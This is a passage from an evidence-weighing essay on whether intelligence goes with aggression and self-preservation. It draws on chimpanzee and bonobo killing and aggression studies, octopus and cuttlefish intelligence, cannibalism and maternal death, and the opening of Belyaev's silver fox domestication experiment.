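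Ferguson's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't quite support his conclusion. If killing benefits the killers only under certain conditions, killings should cluster, so leaving out the clusters removes most of the evidence about what those conditions are. A male killed by his own companions may also have been their rival for mates, in which case his death could benefit them even though it weakened the community. Ferguson does have a good case against the idea that chimpanzees take every low-risk chance to kill. They evidently let many chances pass, or observers would have seen far more deaths.

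Wilson and his co-authors replied that feeding was neither necessary nor sufficient for killing. In their reply, which Horgan published in full, they reported evidence of killing at seven of the eight chimpanzee sites where nobody had fed the animals. They said killings at Gombe and Mahale, another Tanzanian site, continued long after the feeding had stopped. People had fed the bonobos at Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but nobody had seen them kill, and Gombe's baboons lived alongside the same researchers as the chimpanzees but never ganged up to kill one another. Wilson and his co-authors also complained that Ferguson's historical method had no fixed definition of disturbance, which made it too easy to find one after the fact.

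That complaint has grown stronger since. In *Anthropologist Demolishes Claim That War Is in Our Genes* (Horgan 2025), an interview about his 2023 book, Ferguson listed habitat loss, human diseases, captive releases, playback experiments and climate change among the disruptions that lead to intense violence. Hardly any forest in Africa has escaped all of these, so it would be hard to find either a disturbed site that is peaceful or an undisturbed site that is violent. Meanwhile, fieldworkers have reported killings in more kinds of place. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* (Martínez-Íñigo, Baas and colleagues 2021) describes killings in Gabon, and *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* reports the first lethal encounter between communities observed in savannah chimpanzees.

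By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than their tone suggested. Ferguson accepted that chimpanzees sometimes kill without any human influence, and that competition for food can lead to killing. Wilson and his co-authors accepted that people can make that competition worse, and that they had not yet proved killing to be adaptive because they didn't know whether killers had more young.

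### What the Ngogo chimpanzees gained

Ngogo, in Kibale National Park, was the obvious place to look. Between 1998 and 2008 its chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the north-east. In 2009 they moved into that area, which added 6.4 square kilometres to their territory, an increase of 22 per cent. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after it:

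| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance that an infant died before the age of three | 41% | 8% |
| Expected young surviving to age three, for a female who lived to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

The number and ages of the females do not explain the rise in births. A run of good fruit years does not seem to explain it either, because the share of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion than before. Wood and colleagues think the females ate better and the weakened neighbours killed fewer Ngogo infants. Ngogo males fathered all the infants born there, so they benefited too.

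This is the best evidence so far that killing can increase chimpanzees' fitness, but it comes from one community that expanded once. The number of infants is small, so the true improvement in their survival could be much smaller or larger than the table suggests. The comparison also covers the whole community before and after the expansion. A male who stayed at home while others killed would have gained the same extra land, so the figures don't show that killers had more young than other males, which selection between individuals requires. The odds of eight to one make this less of a problem, because if taking part is almost safe, even a slight personal benefit, such as higher standing among the other males, could be enough to favour it.

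With odds like these, each attacker risks so little that the Hawk-Dove game favours attack even for a modest gain. The ability to recognise such conditions is enough to produce killings, without any special love of violence.

### The split at Ngogo

The Ngogo community had 154 chimpanzees in early 2010 and grew to about 200, making it the largest known. It had long contained two loose clusters, the Western and the Central. Members of the two clusters shared a territory, groomed and patrolled together, sometimes mated with one another, and could switch clusters.

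Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* describes an encounter that Aaron Sandel, a primatologist at the University of Texas at Austin, watched on 24 June 2015, when a Western party approached a Central one. Normally the parties would have mingled and then separated. This time the Western chimpanzees fell silent when they heard the others, then ran away, and the Central chimpanzees chased them. Even John Mitani, who had studied the community for twenty years, could not explain it.

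After that the clusters drew apart. The last infant with parents from both had been conceived that March. Chimpanzees, mostly from the Western cluster, began patrolling the new boundary in 2016, and by 2017 the middle of the old territory had become a border, according to Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026). Also in 2017, Western chimpanzees badly injured the Central cluster's highest-ranking male. He had once belonged to the Western cluster, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *These wild chimps have been fighting in a civil war*. By 2018 the split was complete, with 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central one.

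Sandel, Mitani and their colleagues described what happened next in *Science* in April 2026. Between 2018 and 2024 the Western group killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants of the Central group. Another 14 adolescent or adult Central males disappeared without having shown signs of illness. If the Western chimpanzees killed them too, the toll would be 38 instead of 24. Counting only the 24, the Central group lost about 3.4 per cent of its members to these attacks each year, more than thirty times the median for chimpanzee populations. At least two more attacks on Central males have occurred since.

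The attackers belonged to the smaller group. This is consistent with the odds of eight to one in the 2014 comparison, because chimpanzees travel in parties, and the size of a whole group matters less than how many animals are together when two parties meet. A group of 83 can overwhelm a larger one if its males stay together and catch their opponents alone.

It is uncertain why the community split. It happened a year after the deaths of several adult males who may have linked the two clusters, and at about the same time as a change in the male hierarchy, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*. Sandel also suspects that the community's great size and competition for food and mates strained its relationships, although his first guess is that food was not short. He and his colleagues argue that changes in relationships alone can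 turn companions into enemies. Wilson, who took no part in the study, agreed that relationships mattered but asked what had made them change. He suggested competition over good feeding areas, or differences in the males' ages and kinship.

If the community's size did contribute, the earlier conquest may eventually have helped to split it, though nobody has tested this. The extra land led to a baby boom, which perhaps made the community too large to hold together.

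At Gombe too, relationships had clustered, new males had reached the top, and several males who linked the clusters had died before the split. *Flexibility in the social structure of male chimpanzees* adds that males in both communities had formed cliques beforehand, and that both communities had unusually many males for their number of females. The resemblance makes it less likely that bananas caused the Gombe split, since Ngogo's chimpanzees never had any. People did affect Ngogo, however, by bringing in a respiratory disease that killed 25 of its chimpanzees in 2017. This was two years after the first chase, so the disease cannot have started the conflict, but it may have helped make the separation final.

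Headlines called the conflict a civil war. Sandel cautioned against the term, though Scientific American quotes him using it. Wilson thought "a group fission followed by fighting" was more accurate, because in a civil war at least one side is trying to keep the society together. Genetic evidence suggests that a chimpanzee community splits permanently only about once in 500 years, and Gombe and Ngogo are the only recorded cases. The killing rate in those years is therefore a poor guide to chimpanzees in general, though killings of ordinary neighbours are much more widespread.

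### Bonobos and their neighbours

Bonobos also live in distinct groups with their own ranges, but when two groups meet they often mingle. Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* describes these associations as tolerant and cooperative. The fullest account is Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck's 2023 report from Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where members of neighbouring groups groomed one another, shared food and formed alliances. The bonobos that cooperated across groups were not close relatives and often got nothing immediate in return. Those that cooperated most within their own group also tended to cooperate most with outsiders, and they sought out partners who did the same. These relationships suggest that hostility to strangers is not an inevitable result of living in groups, or of being clever enough to tell members from outsiders.

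Bonobos seem to kill one another very rarely. The suspected killing in the 2014 comparison took place at Lomako. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (2026), Bryon, Roth and colleagues knew of no other reports of bonobos killing infants or of several bonobos together killing a member of their own group.

One suspected killing in 92 years of observation is good evidence that bonobos kill less often than eastern chimpanzees, even allowing for killings that come in clusters, but almost no evidence that they kill less often than western chimpanzees. Wilson and colleagues estimated that eastern chimpanzees killed about thirty times as often as bonobos, and western chimpanzees less than twice as often. Over those 92 years, observers should have recorded about 31 killings if bonobos killed at the eastern rate and two if they killed at the western rate.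 To distinguish reliably between rates as low as those of bonobos and western chimpanzees, researchers would need more than two thousand years of observation of each, added up across communities.

Western chimpanzees may be as instructive as bonobos. They belong to the same species as the chimpanzees of Gombe and Ngogo, and there is no reason to think they are less intelligent, yet they appear to kill about a fifteenth as often. Their small, sparse communities explain part of the difference. But *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* points out that at Taï, in Ivory Coast, killing was rare even when communities were larger and more crowded than they are now. Where food is plentiful and predictable, chimpanzees can travel in larger mixed parties, so two parties that meet are more evenly matched.

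The same reasoning may apply to bonobos. They are thought to have abundant, evenly spread food in their forests, which they don't share with gorillas. A bonobo is less often alone than a chimpanzee, so its neighbours have fewer chances to attack it eight against one. Females can also stay together and back one another against males. Another proposal is that bonobos in effect domesticated themselves because females chose gentler mates. Ferguson thinks differences in social organisation are enough to explain the difference in behaviour, without bonobos having an inborn tendency to be gentler. None of these explanations depends on one species being more intelligent than the other, so it makes little difference to claim B which is right.

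### Do bonobos fight less?

Killings are so rare that we can learn little from them about everyday aggression. When researchers began to compare everyday aggression in chimpanzees and bonobos directly, the bonobos' reputation for gentleness seemed much more doubtful.

In 2024, Maud Mouginot and colleagues compared how often male bonobos and chimpanzees were aggressive. They followed 12 bonobos in three groups at Kokolopori and 15 chimpanzees in two groups at Gombe. Surprisingly, the bonobos' rate was about three times the chimpanzees', and it was still higher when the researchers counted only physical attacks such as hitting and biting. Kokolopori is also where Samuni and Surbeck had seen neighbours grooming and sharing food.

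In a comparison of two other sites, however, male chimpanzees at Kalinzu, in Uganda, were physically aggressive more often than male bonobos at Wamba. Both comparisons included too few groups to show whether the differences were between species or only between places.

Bryon and colleagues tried to solve this problem by observing many more groups, in zoos, where food and predators vary much less. The 22 groups contained 189 animals aged seven or older (101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos). Observers used the same list of behaviours for both species and recorded every aggressive act they saw, including charges, tense lunges and bites. Of the 3,243 acts aimed at a particular individual, 1,193 involved physical contact.

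After adjusting for differences between groups and for observation time, Bryon and colleagues found no difference between the species in overall or physical aggression. The species did differ in who attacked whom. Male chimpanzees were nearly six times as aggressive as female chimpanzees, whereas male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive. Female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did, while attacks by males on females made up a larger share of aggression among chimpanzees. Males of the two species attacked other males at similar rates. These results fit poorly with the idea that bonobo evolution tamed the males, but they are consistent with the high rank of bonobo females.

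Aggression varied considerably among the groups. Two of the three most aggressive groups were bonobos, and so were two of the three least aggressive. A comparison of only one group from each species could therefore have made either species look more aggressive, and this may have happened in the comparisons of wild groups.

The finding of "no difference" is also imprecise, because the estimates allow for bonobos being anything from half as aggressive as chimpanzees to more than twice as aggressive. The analysis left out 3,344 aggressive acts with no clear target, more than it included, so the comparison would understate the aggression of a species that often displays at nobody in particular. The animals had no neighbouring groups to fight, and several of the bonobo groups contained five or fewer individuals of the ages studied. Zoo data can show how these apes treat their companions when food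 is reliable, but not what would happen if they met a stranger in the wild.

### Frequent fights and deadly ones

Male bonobos at Kokolopori fight more often than male chimpanzees at Gombe, but only the chimpanzees have a record of killing. How each species fights may help explain this. Chimpanzees that attack in groups are often all male, while groups of bonobo attackers are usually all female or mixed. It generally takes several males to hold down and kill a grown chimpanzee, as even Ferguson agrees, so males that fight one on one may fight often without any deaths.

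The Hawk-Dove game gives a reason to expect this, because Hawks become more common as injuries become less harmful. A male chimpanzee who starts a quarrel may also face his opponent's allies, so he has good reason to start fewer quarrels.

Other primates show a similar separation between everyday aggression and killing. In *Origins of violence*, Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) gathered data on 100 wild primate species, including humans. In 22 per cent of species, adults had killed an adult of another group at least once, in 19 per cent an adult of their own group, and in 65 per cent an infant. Species that did one of these things were more likely to do the others. But how often animals threatened, chased or hit one another was a poor guide to whether they killed. This result is less certain for species that kill rarely, because the data show only whether a species has ever been seen to kill,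 and one that has not been watched for long may be wrongly counted as one that doesn't.

### What the pair shows about claims A and B

Bonobos fit the weak form of claim A, that every intelligent species shows some aggression. They threaten, chase and bite one another, and at some sites they do so more than chimpanzees. They are a good candidate for an exception to the stronger claim that every intelligent species regularly kills its own kind, but the evidence comes from only four communities, and a few well-documented killings could change that assessment.

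Chimpanzees and bonobos hardly differ in intelligence, so comparing them can show how much aggression varies when intelligence stays roughly the same, but not whether aggression rises with intelligence. Rates of killing vary a great deal, both between bonobos and eastern chimpanzees and between chimpanzee populations. Everyday aggression varies so much between groups of the same species that any difference between the two species is hard to find. A defender of claim B can still say that intelligence raises aggression on average across many species. But intelligence would have to be one influence among several, and the number of males, the food supply and the chance of catching a rival alone can easily outweigh it.

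Intelligence may still matter to the way chimpanzees kill. They patrol borders in silence and hold back until the odds favour them, which looks like proactive aggression, and Majolo and colleagues note that killing adults is easier for animals that can cooperate and plan. Bonobos presumably have much the same abilities and use them to make friends in neighbouring groups. Wolves, lions and some ants also kill in groups, so group killing doesn't require an ape's intelligence.

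## Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish: intelligence without societies or long lives

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish can show what intelligence is like in animals that, unlike chimpanzees and bonobos, neither live in groups nor live for decades. They are cephalopods, a class of molluscs, and their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, so their intelligence evolved separately from that of apes and crows.

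The evidence from cephalopods does not refute claim A, because octopuses fight and sometimes eat one another. It cannot settle claim B, because basic information about aggression is missing for most cephalopod species. But most octopus mothers stop eating and die after laying their eggs, which is hard to reconcile with claim C if it refers to individual survival. Cephalopods are also evidence against two assumptions that often lie behind claims A and B: that intelligence evolves only in complex societies, and that intelligent animals tend to band together against outsiders.

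### Evidence of intelligence

An octopus has up to 500 million neurons, and as many as 60 per cent of them lie outside the central brain, where they help to control the arms. Such a nervous system is hard to compare with an ape's, so behaviour is better evidence of intelligence. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Grow Smart and Die Young*, reviewed experiments in which octopuses took the lids off jars and opened opaque boxes to reach hidden prey. In another experiment, octopuses pulled an L-shaped food container out of a crevice whichever way it lay, and whether or not they could see it. Amodio and colleagues argue that trial and error alone cannot explain the octopuses' success with the jars and the L-shaped containers.

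Wild veined octopuses collect coconut shell halves, carry them across the seabed and later fit them together as a shelter. This may be planning, because carrying the shells makes an octopus slow and conspicuous and gives it no protection until it stops. Another, simpler possibility is that an octopus that once survived an attack inside a shell learnt to associate shells with safety. When the review appeared, nobody had done the controlled experiments needed to rule this out.

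Cuttlefish can deceive one another. A small male can show a courtship pattern on the side of his body facing a female while imitating a female's colours on the side facing a rival male. Male mourning cuttlefish reportedly do this only when there is one female and one rival, perhaps because a second rival could see the courtship pattern. The Machiavellian hypothesis predicts this kind of trick, but cuttlefish use it without forming lasting relationships.

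Octopuses learn, solve unfamiliar problems and adjust their behaviour to reach a goal, which is enough to make them intelligent. But Amodio and colleagues warn that simple mechanisms can produce flexible behaviour, and that few experiments have investigated which mechanisms cephalopods use, so it would be rash to rank an octopus alongside a chimpanzee or a crow.

### Short lives and the loss of the shell

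Theories based on apes, crows and whales usually link intelligence to a long life, since a large brain takes a lot of time and energy to grow and an animal may need years to benefit from it. Cephalopods break this pattern, as a comparison by Amodio and colleagues shows:

| | Cephalopods | Crow family | Whales and dolphins | Apes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lifespan | 6 months to 2 years | Over 15 years | Over 40 years | Over 40 years |
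| Social life | Solitary, or in anonymous schools | Pairs or groups | Family groups | Groups |
| Care of hatched or newborn young | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breeding | Usually once | Repeatedly | Repeatedly | Repeatedly |

Amodio and colleagues trace this combination to the loss of the shell. About 530 million years ago, some snail-like molluscs began using their shells to float. Arms and a centralised brain seem to have evolved at about the same time, perhaps because the animals now had to steer through open water and handle objects. About 275 million years ago, the shell became internal in the ancestors of cuttlefish and squid, and the ancestors of octopuses lost it.

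According to the hypothesis, losing their heavy shells let cephalopods live in many new habitats and squeeze into crevices for food, which gave them new problems to solve. It also left their soft, nutritious bodies unprotected. Fish, seabirds, whales and other cephalopods hunted them by sight, sound and smell. No single defence worked against all these predators, so selection favoured animals that could choose the right defence for each. Young cuttlefish, for example, display false eyespots to predators that hunt by sight but simply flee from those that hunt by smell. Predators also made adults unlikely to survive for long, and where adult survival is low, selection favours early breeding and a short life.

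Cephalopods that face fewer predators give the hypothesis some support. Nautiluses, which kept their shells, live for up to 20 years and breed several times. Vampire squid, which live in deep water where predators are scarce, also breed more than once. *Deep-Sea Octopus (Graneledone boreopacifica) Conducts the Longest-Known Egg-Brooding Period of Any Animal* describes a female that researchers found in 2007 on a rock 1,397 metres deep off California. They returned 18 times over the next four and a half years, and each time she was guarding the same eggs.

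Cold water could also explain why deep-sea octopuses have such slow life cycles, since the young grow more slowly at low temperatures. A longer life does not always mean repeated breeding. *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* reports that some cold-water and deep-sea octopuses live an estimated seven to ten years but still breed once and die.

Several groups of sea slugs and their relatives also lost their shells and evolved short lives, but they defended themselves with poisons or camouflage and did not evolve large brains. Amodio and colleagues suggest that cephalopods already had fairly complex brains when they lost their shells, which selection could then develop further. This is plausible, but it means that losing a shell is not enough to make an animal intelligent.

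### The asocial brain hypothesis

If cephalopods did not need large brains to deal with companions, there must be another way for large brains to evolve. The asocial brain hypothesis describes one. It comes from a mathematical model that Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues built to explain large brains in social animals such as primates. Each individual in the model has a brain of a certain size, a stock of useful knowledge, and a tendency to learn either from others or by itself. The reasoning runs as follows:

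1. Brain tissue uses energy and takes time to grow, so selection favours the smallest brain that will do the job.
2. A larger brain can hold more useful knowledge, such as how to open a shellfish or avoid a predator.
3. An animal with more knowledge has more young, or is more likely to live long enough to breed.
4. Selection therefore enlarges the brain only as long as the extra knowledge is worth more than the extra tissue takes to run.
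5. If animals can copy one another accurately, selection favours learning from others. If they cannot, it favours learning alone.

Suppose a slightly larger brain lets an octopus learn to open a new kind of clam. If the extra tissue uses ten units of energy a day and each clam supplies two, selection would favour the larger brain only on reefs where the octopus can find more than five of these clams a day. Where the clams are scarcer, it would favour the smaller brain. Companions would make no difference, because the octopus learns nothing from them.

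Across a wide range of simulated conditions, the model mostly produced animals that learnt mainly by themselves. For such animals, it predicts larger brains in richer habitats, but either no link between brain size and social life or a negative one. It also predicts a short youth, because a young animal without experienced elders to copy gains less by postponing adulthood and does better to start using what it knows.

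Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, tested these predictions, which they had registered publicly. Muthukrishna was one of the team. They searched 3,933 papers for information on the 79 species whose adult brains somebody had measured, and allowed for body size and shared ancestry. Only habitat, depth and a simple measure of social life were available for every species. The table compares the estimated effect of each with that of body size, which is the strongest influence on brain size:

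| Feature | Link with brain size | Strength compared with body size | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living on or near the seafloor | Larger brains | About two-thirds | Yes |
| Greater minimum depth | Smaller brains | About a quarter | Yes |
| Greater maximum depth | Smaller brains | About an eighth | No |
| Living in schools | Smaller brains | About a third | No |

Shallow water and the seafloor generally have more food and more kinds of prey than deep or open water, so the results for habitat and minimum depth fit the hypothesis. Social life had no clear effect. The result was much the same among the 54 species of squid and cuttlefish alone, so it was not just due to octopuses being both solitary and large-brained.

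Basava and colleagues decline to conclude that rich habitats caused large brains to evolve. Larger brains may instead have allowed some species to move into more complicated habitats, or habitat may have affected some other trait that evolved together with brain size. They had no direct measure of how much food each species could get. The 79 species they studied are about a tenth of living cephalopod species, and they had measurements from only one animal for most of these.

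The results for social life only weakly support this particular model. It allows for no link or a negative one between social life and brain size, so only a clear positive link would have counted against it, and other ecological theories make much the same prediction. The comparison was also not a very demanding test of the social intelligence hypothesis. A squid in a school of strangers does not have to remember allies or repair friendships, so there is little reason to expect schooling to require a larger brain. The more important evidence is that large brains evolved in a group of animals with no complex societies.

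That weakens one argument for claim B, because an animal can become intelligent without outwitting members of its own group. But competition and danger from their own kind may still have contributed to cephalopods' intelligence, even though they live mostly alone. Amodio and colleagues point out that cephalopods mate with many partners during a short breeding season, and that a mate may be a cannibal. Quick judgement would be useful in such encounters.

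### Cannibals and fighters

Cannibalism is common in cephalopods. Basava and colleagues found reports of it in 21 of their 79 species, and no information either way for most of the others. Hatchlings from the same clutch often eat one another, and female octopuses sometimes kill males after mating. Some octopuses suffocate their victims by wrapping their arms around them, which keeps water from reaching the gills. Cannibalism counts as aggression here because it harms a member of the same species, even though the cannibal may be hunting for food more than fighting a rival.

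Captivity makes aggression worse. Octopuses and cuttlefish confined together may fight or eat each other, especially if they differ in size or have too little food (Browning, Burn and colleagues, 2025, *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*). Reports from tanks and traps are therefore a poor guide to how often this happens in the sea.

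The theory of animal contests gives some reason to expect fierce fights between animals that breed only once, and an octopus also gains food by killing a smaller one. But male giant cuttlefish adjust their tactics to a rival's size and fighting ability, and male algae octopuses avoid guarding a mate when larger males are nearby. Both behaviours are much like the rule of attacking when larger and retreating when smaller.

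The most unusual evidence of aggression comes from Jervis Bay, in Australia, where gloomy octopuses live close together because food is plentiful but shelter is scarce. *In the line of fire* (Godfrey-Smith, Scheel and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 21 hours of video of roughly ten octopuses, recorded in 2015. The animals sometimes gathered silt, shells or algae in their arms and blasted the material away with the siphon, the tube they use for jet propulsion, which they held under their arms. Some throws travelled several body lengths.

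The researchers counted 102 throws. About half came within two minutes of an interaction with another octopus, such as a fight, a mating attempt or a reach with an arm. Most of the rest came while an octopus was cleaning its den or after it had eaten. Seventeen throws hit another octopus.

A hit could be an accident, so Godfrey-Smith and colleagues looked for differences between throws. Octopuses usually threw from between their two front arms. Six of the 14 throws at other angles hit another octopus, compared with 11 of the 84 from between the front arms. Octopuses threw silt more often after interactions, and shells more often while cleaning their dens. Throws by octopuses with a dark or otherwise uniform colour also hit more often, and earlier work at the site had linked dark colours to aggression.

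Two sequences are especially suggestive. In about an hour, one female threw material 17 times and hit other octopuses nine times. Eight of those hits were on a neighbour she had been grappling with on and off. In footage from 2016, another female threw material ten times and hit a male five times after he had repeatedly tried to mate with her. He ducked during four of the throws, the last two times before she had released anything.

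The evidence that octopuses deliberately aim at each other is reasonable but not conclusive. More vigorous throws might hit more often just because they travel further. An octopus that watches a neighbour while cleaning its den might also hit it by accident, though this would not explain the unusual angles. The statistical tests treated each throw separately, but two females made two-thirds of the throws in 2015, and one female made more than half of the hits in a single hour. The patterns could therefore reflect the habits of very few animals. Nobody saw an octopus throw anything back, and no hit immediately started a fight. Octopuses interacted 1,543 times in the 2015 videos, so most encounters involved no throwing.

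### Neighbours, shared dens and rank

Octopuses can also tolerate one another. *Octopus laqueus*, a small species found around Okinawa and in other warm waters, often lives within a few metres of others of its kind. *Social tolerance in Octopus laqueus* (Edsinger, Pnini and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which groups of about six lived in tanks with clay pots as dens. In mixed groups with a pot for each animal, an average of fewer than two of the six shared a pot on any day. With only two pots for six animals, an average of five shared. The octopuses typically did not eat one another, despite differing in size. The researchers concluded that the octopuses preferred to be alone but wanted shelter more. They fed each animal separately every day, so the experiment does not show how tolerant hungry octopuses would be.

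A few species are more social. In aquariums, Caldwell, Ross and colleagues confirmed that mating pairs of the larger Pacific striped octopus sometimes share a den (*Behavior and Body Patterns of the Larger Pacific Striped Octopus*, 2015).

Common octopuses seem to recognise animals they have met. Tricarico, Borrelli and colleagues (2011), in *I Know My Neighbour*, put 24 pairs of similar size together for 15 minutes a day over three days, then gave half the animals a new partner. Octopuses that kept their partner took longer to approach it, touched it less and avoided it more than those given a new one. If the octopuses had only become used to company, they would have treated strangers the same way. The experiment does not show whether octopuses know one another as individuals or only tell familiar animals from unfamiliar ones. Either ability could explain why neighbours in the wild seldom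 fight, since a stranger may be looking for a den but a known neighbour already has one.

In the same experiment, one member of a pair usually became dominant. Familiar partners kept the same order, but in eight of the 12 new pairs the formerly dominant octopus became subordinate. Groups of octopuses in laboratories also form hierarchies, and the top animal may take the best den. These hierarchies may be a product of captivity, because lizards and cats that live alone in the wild also form them when confined together. They still show that an animal can give way to another without belonging to a society.

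Octopuses are therefore poor examples of gentleness, but much better examples of intelligence without group conquest. They hunt and fight alone, and none of this research describes several octopuses joining forces to attack a neighbour or take its territory. Killing is so safe for chimpanzees when they outnumber their victim eight to one. An octopus has no allies to give it those odds, and being clever enough to open a jar does not give an animal allies or a reason to look for them.

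### Mothers that stop eating

The death of octopus mothers is the strongest evidence from cephalopods against claim C. A female usually lays a single clutch, attaches it to a rock or the wall of her den, and guards it until it hatches. She strokes the eggs with her suckers and blows water over them. Meanwhile she eats less and less, and she dies at about the time they hatch.

Wang and Ragsdale (2018), in *Multiple optic gland signaling pathways implicated in octopus maternal behaviors and death*, followed this decline in 16 California two-spot octopuses. Before mating, females left their dens and pounced on crabs. At first, mothers stayed with their eggs and grabbed any crab that came within reach, but after about eight days they stopped eating, even though there were always live crabs in the tank. About 11 days later they began to deteriorate. They left their eggs, and some repeatedly slammed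 into the corners of the tank, causing wounds that did not heal. They groomed themselves so much that their arms became tangled, and a few ate the tips of their own arms.

Starvation alone does not explain why octopus mothers die after breeding. Female common octopuses can go without food for more than 38 days in a laboratory and remain alert and active. An experiment by the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky showed in 1977 that laying eggs does not leave mothers too exhausted to recover either. He removed the optic glands, two small organs near the eyes that resemble the pituitary gland in vertebrates, from Caribbean two-spot octopuses that were guarding eggs and had already stopped eating. The females left their eggs, started eating again and gained weight, and some mated again. They lived 5.75 months longer than mothers that still had their glands.

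Biologists concluded that the glands released some kind of "self-destruct" hormone. Wang and Ragsdale measured gene activity in the glands and found several changes rather than one. Genes for small signalling molecules that control feeding became much less active after mating, while genes for making steroids became more active. When the mothers stopped eating, the glands also made more of a molecule that interferes with insulin signalling and causes tissues to waste away in fruit flies. The changes in the feeding signals did not appear in the octopuses' arms, so they were not just a general symptom of ageing.

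Wang, Pergande and colleagues (2022), in *Steroid hormones of the octopus self-destruct system*, then analysed the chemicals and found that mothers' glands increased production along three pathways. One makes pregnenolone and progesterone, which are associated with pregnancy in other animals. Another makes substances that are normally converted into bile acids. The third makes 7-dehydrocholesterol, from which the body produces cholesterol. According to the University of Chicago's account of the research, high levels of 7-dehydrocholesterol are toxic to people, and children with a genetic disorder that causes them may repeatedly injure themselves. Octopus mothers also injure themselves, but nobody in these experiments gave the chemicals to healthy octopuses or blocked the pathways one at a time, so it remains uncertain which pathway stops a mother from eating and which kills her.

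Not all octopuses behave this way. Brooding common octopuses cut their food by about 90 per cent but do not stop eating completely, according to *Cephalopods as Predators*. A more important exception is *Octopus chierchiae*, a striped species about the size of a grape, which breeds repeatedly. Scientists at the Marine Biological Laboratory (MBL) in Massachusetts bred several generations of it in 2019, and females can lay up to 12 clutches, according to MBL's *lesser pacific striped octopus*. All soft-bodied cephalopods have optic glands, so the presence of the glands alone does not make an octopus die after breeding once. Comparing the glands of *O. chierchiae* with those of other species may show why some octopuses survive breeding and others do not.

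### Why selection might favour the death

Wang and Ragsdale suggest that a mother's death may protect her young from her. Octopuses are cannibals, and a hungry mother could eat many of her thousands of hatchlings. If she was unlikely to breed again, a gene that killed her before she ate them could spread through her surviving young. But a mother could also avoid eating her young by leaving, or by not recognising them as food. *O. chierchiae* also fits the explanation poorly, because the mother goes on living and eating. Her young have no drifting stage, so they are likely to stay near her. Males also lose their appetites and die, although they have no eggs to guard.

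Wang and Ragsdale also suggest that if octopuses did not die after breeding, large old animals might leave little food for the young, because octopuses keep growing as adults and can double their weight in a month. This explanation has the same weakness as Wynne-Edwards's explanation of restraint, since females that survived and bred again would usually leave more descendants. It works only if a mother's death mostly benefits her own offspring, which is probably not the case where hatchlings drift away before they settle.

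The hypothesis of Amodio and colleagues avoids this problem. When predators leave a mother little chance of breeding again, a single fatal effort becomes more worthwhile, as in Charnov and Schaffer's model. Fasting fits this explanation because a mother that hunts leaves her eggs unguarded and may not come back. Her final decline may be a side effect. The optic glands also control when an octopus becomes sexually mature, so selection may have preserved hormones that help her breed and guard her eggs even though they later kill her. The hypothesis is compatible with the months of extra life that Wodinsky's females had, because they lived in tanks, where no eel or seal could reach them. In the sea, many might have died anyway.

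Predation seems the best starting point, but it does not explain why deep-sea octopuses that live for years still breed only once, or why *O. chierchiae* breeds more than once. More than one explanation may be right, and their relative importance may differ between species.

### Octopuses that fight for their lives

A defender of claim C can reply that octopuses protect themselves vigorously until they breed. They camouflage themselves, squirt ink, and may give up an arm to a predator and grow another. A film crew recorded one common octopus covering itself with stones and shells when sharks were hunting it.

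Salvador, Cabanellas-Reboredo and colleagues (2024), in *The best defense is a good offense*, analysed divers' videos of three conger eels attacking common octopuses off northern Spain. In two videos, the eel had seized the octopus by three of its arms. Each octopus wrapped its other arms around the eel's head, covering its eyes and blocking its gills, and took hold again when the eel shook itself free. One octopus escaped after the eel let go, and that eel appeared to be missing an eye. The other octopus got away after the divers separated it from the eel. Both octopuses lost at least one arm. In the third video, the octopus had been bitten across the body and did not resist, though it may already have been dying when filming began.

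Selection strongly favours escape in an octopus that has yet to breed. The same selection produces a brooding mother that ignores a crab in front of her and starves, and Wodinsky's experiment shows that her own glands prevent her from recovering. Self-preservation in octopuses lasts about as long as it helps them to reproduce. Their intelligence does not extend it, since octopuses that can work out how to open a jar still stop eating when they brood.

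## Reducing aggression by selection: foxes, dogs and humans

A breeding experiment comes closer to showing what happens when aggression alone changes than a comparison of octopuses and apes, which differ in many other ways. If breeders choose the gentlest animals in every generation and their descendants become less intelligent, aggression and intelligence may depend on the same genes, which would support claim B. If the descendants become gentler but stay just as intelligent, the two traits can evolve separately. The best-known experiment of this kind began in the Soviet Union in 1959.

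### Belyaev's foxes

The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to know why so many domestic animals have floppy ears, curled tails and patchy coats, which are rare in their wild relatives. He suspected that these traits were side effects of selection for tameness, because genes that affect fear and aggression act through hormones and brain chemistry, which also guide an animal's growth. To test this, he bred silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, starting with 30 males and 100 females, most from a fur farm in Estonia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the first forty years of the experiment in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

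The team selected only for tameness. An experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month to six or seven months, offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. Foxes that fled or bit went into the lowest class, those that tolerated handling into the middle one, and those that wagged their tails and whined at people into the highest. In the later years, the team bred only 4 or 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females. The foxes lived in cages, had little contact with people and received no training, so experience was unlikely to explain a change over the generations.

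By the sixth generation, some pups were so friendly that the team added a class for them, the "domesticated elite". Like dogs, these foxes whimpered for attention and licked people. They made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations. *What did domestication do to dogs?* (Udell, Dorey and Wynne, 2010) gives a lower figure, almost half at the thirtieth generation, but the trend is the same.

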